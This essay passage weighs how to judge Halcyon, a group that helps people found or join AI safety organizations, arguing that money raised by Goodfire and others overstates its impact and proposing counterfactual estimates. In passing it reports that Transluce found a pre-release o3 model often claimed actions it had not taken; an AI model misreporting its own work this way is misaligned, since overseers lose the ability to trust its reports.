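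So the $250 million total probably doesn't depend on a single company. But Goodfire and AIUC, the two companies where Halcyon's early role is on record, had raised $72 million between them by October 2025. If the total includes that money, the remaining $178 million or so went to organizations with no public account of Halcyon helping their founders before launch. Halcyon may have done a great deal for some of these organizations, but outsiders can't tell.

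### What the totals measure

Of the hundred or more people Halcyon has advised, presumably some founded organizations or took jobs, while others stayed where they were or are still deciding. Three known placements out of a hundred don't establish a 3% success rate, since most successes may be private, and the hundred isn't a count of new leaders in AI safety. More useful figures would be the number who changed jobs within, say, a year of first talking to Halcyon, and the number still working in the field a year after that.

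Fundraising is useful evidence because people outside Halcyon decide whether to invest. Investors like Lightspeed and Menlo examined Goodfire and backed it, which is decent evidence that Ho and his co-founders are capable. It's much weaker evidence about safety. McCormick says he almost never uses the phrase "AI safety" with investors. He talks about tools that make models "more performant and more steerable and safer", and the investors get excited. That is a sensible way to pitch, but it means investors may be paying mostly for better performance.

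Goodfire reports that it used interpretability to halve an AI model's hallucinations and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. Both results are worthwhile, but neither is much evidence of whether the company can detect an advanced AI system that is deceiving its makers, although progress on the underlying science might help with that too. McCormick's examples of what AIUC's insurance would cover are a chatbot that misstates company policy and a data leak. He hopes insurers will push AI companies toward safety, as he says they pushed carmakers to fit seat belts. But insurers are good at pricing losses that happen often, and the disasters that most worry people in AI safety have never happened.

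Transluce offers the strongest case against ranking organizations by how much money they raise. It was seeking $11 million for a year's work, less than a thirteenth of Goodfire's last round. It reports that more than 25 organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent testing groups, have used its tool for analyzing AI agents. Transluce also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often made up actions it claimed to have taken. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lab's output "among the best safety research out there". These measures are also partial, and Transluce selected most of them for a fundraising appeal, but unlike funding, they concern what the lab does about AI risk.

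McCormick's own theory gives another reason to discount the money raised. He argues that talented leaders come first because they are good at raising funds and recruiting. If so, people like Ho would have raised a lot of money for whatever they did next, with or without Halcyon. A high total then shows that Halcyon picks good fundraisers, but not how much it helped them.

### Estimating Halcyon's contribution

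Halcyon's contribution depends on what these people would have done without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ho had a 50% chance of founding an interpretability company by the end of 2024 without Halcyon and a 90% chance with it. Halcyon's expected contribution would be 40% of the difference between Goodfire's value and the value of whatever Ho would have done instead. If he would have founded Goodfire a year later anyway, Halcyon's contribution is the benefit of having the company a year sooner. That could still be large in a field moving this fast, but it's far less than the company's full value.

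Halcyon's contribution is harder to estimate when others also helped. Goodfire might have failed without any one of Halcyon's retreat, South Park Commons' room or Lightspeed's money. Each organization could then truthfully claim to have been essential, and adding up their claims would count Goodfire three times. Similar help is also available elsewhere. Constellation's job advertisement for a *Talent Mobilization Lead* describes spotting promising people "before others do" and guiding them through career changes, which is close to what Halcyon does. Someone like Kvist, already well known in the field, could have found similar help there or from another funder. A company executive who knew nobody in AI safety would have had fewer alternatives, so Halcyon's effect on that person is likely to be greater.

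A serious estimate of Halcyon's effect would start with everyone it advises, including those who do nothing afterwards. At the first meeting, Halcyon could ask each person what they expect to be doing in two years and how likely they are to move into AI safety without help. Answers given in advance would be more reliable than the later recollections of founders who are grateful for the help. Halcyon could then follow up and compare these people with similar people it nearly helped, such as those who just missed a grant or couldn't attend a retreat. The comparison would be imperfect, because Halcyon presumably chooses the people it thinks most likely to succeed, and there may be too few near misses to learn much from.

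Evaluating Halcyon's placements would also require judging whether the resulting organizations make AI safer and what the founders gave up to start them. Most of Halcyon's recruits probably gave up little safety work, since jobs like running a recruiting company do little to reduce AI risk, but someone who leaves a good safety team to found a startup could give up a considerable amount.
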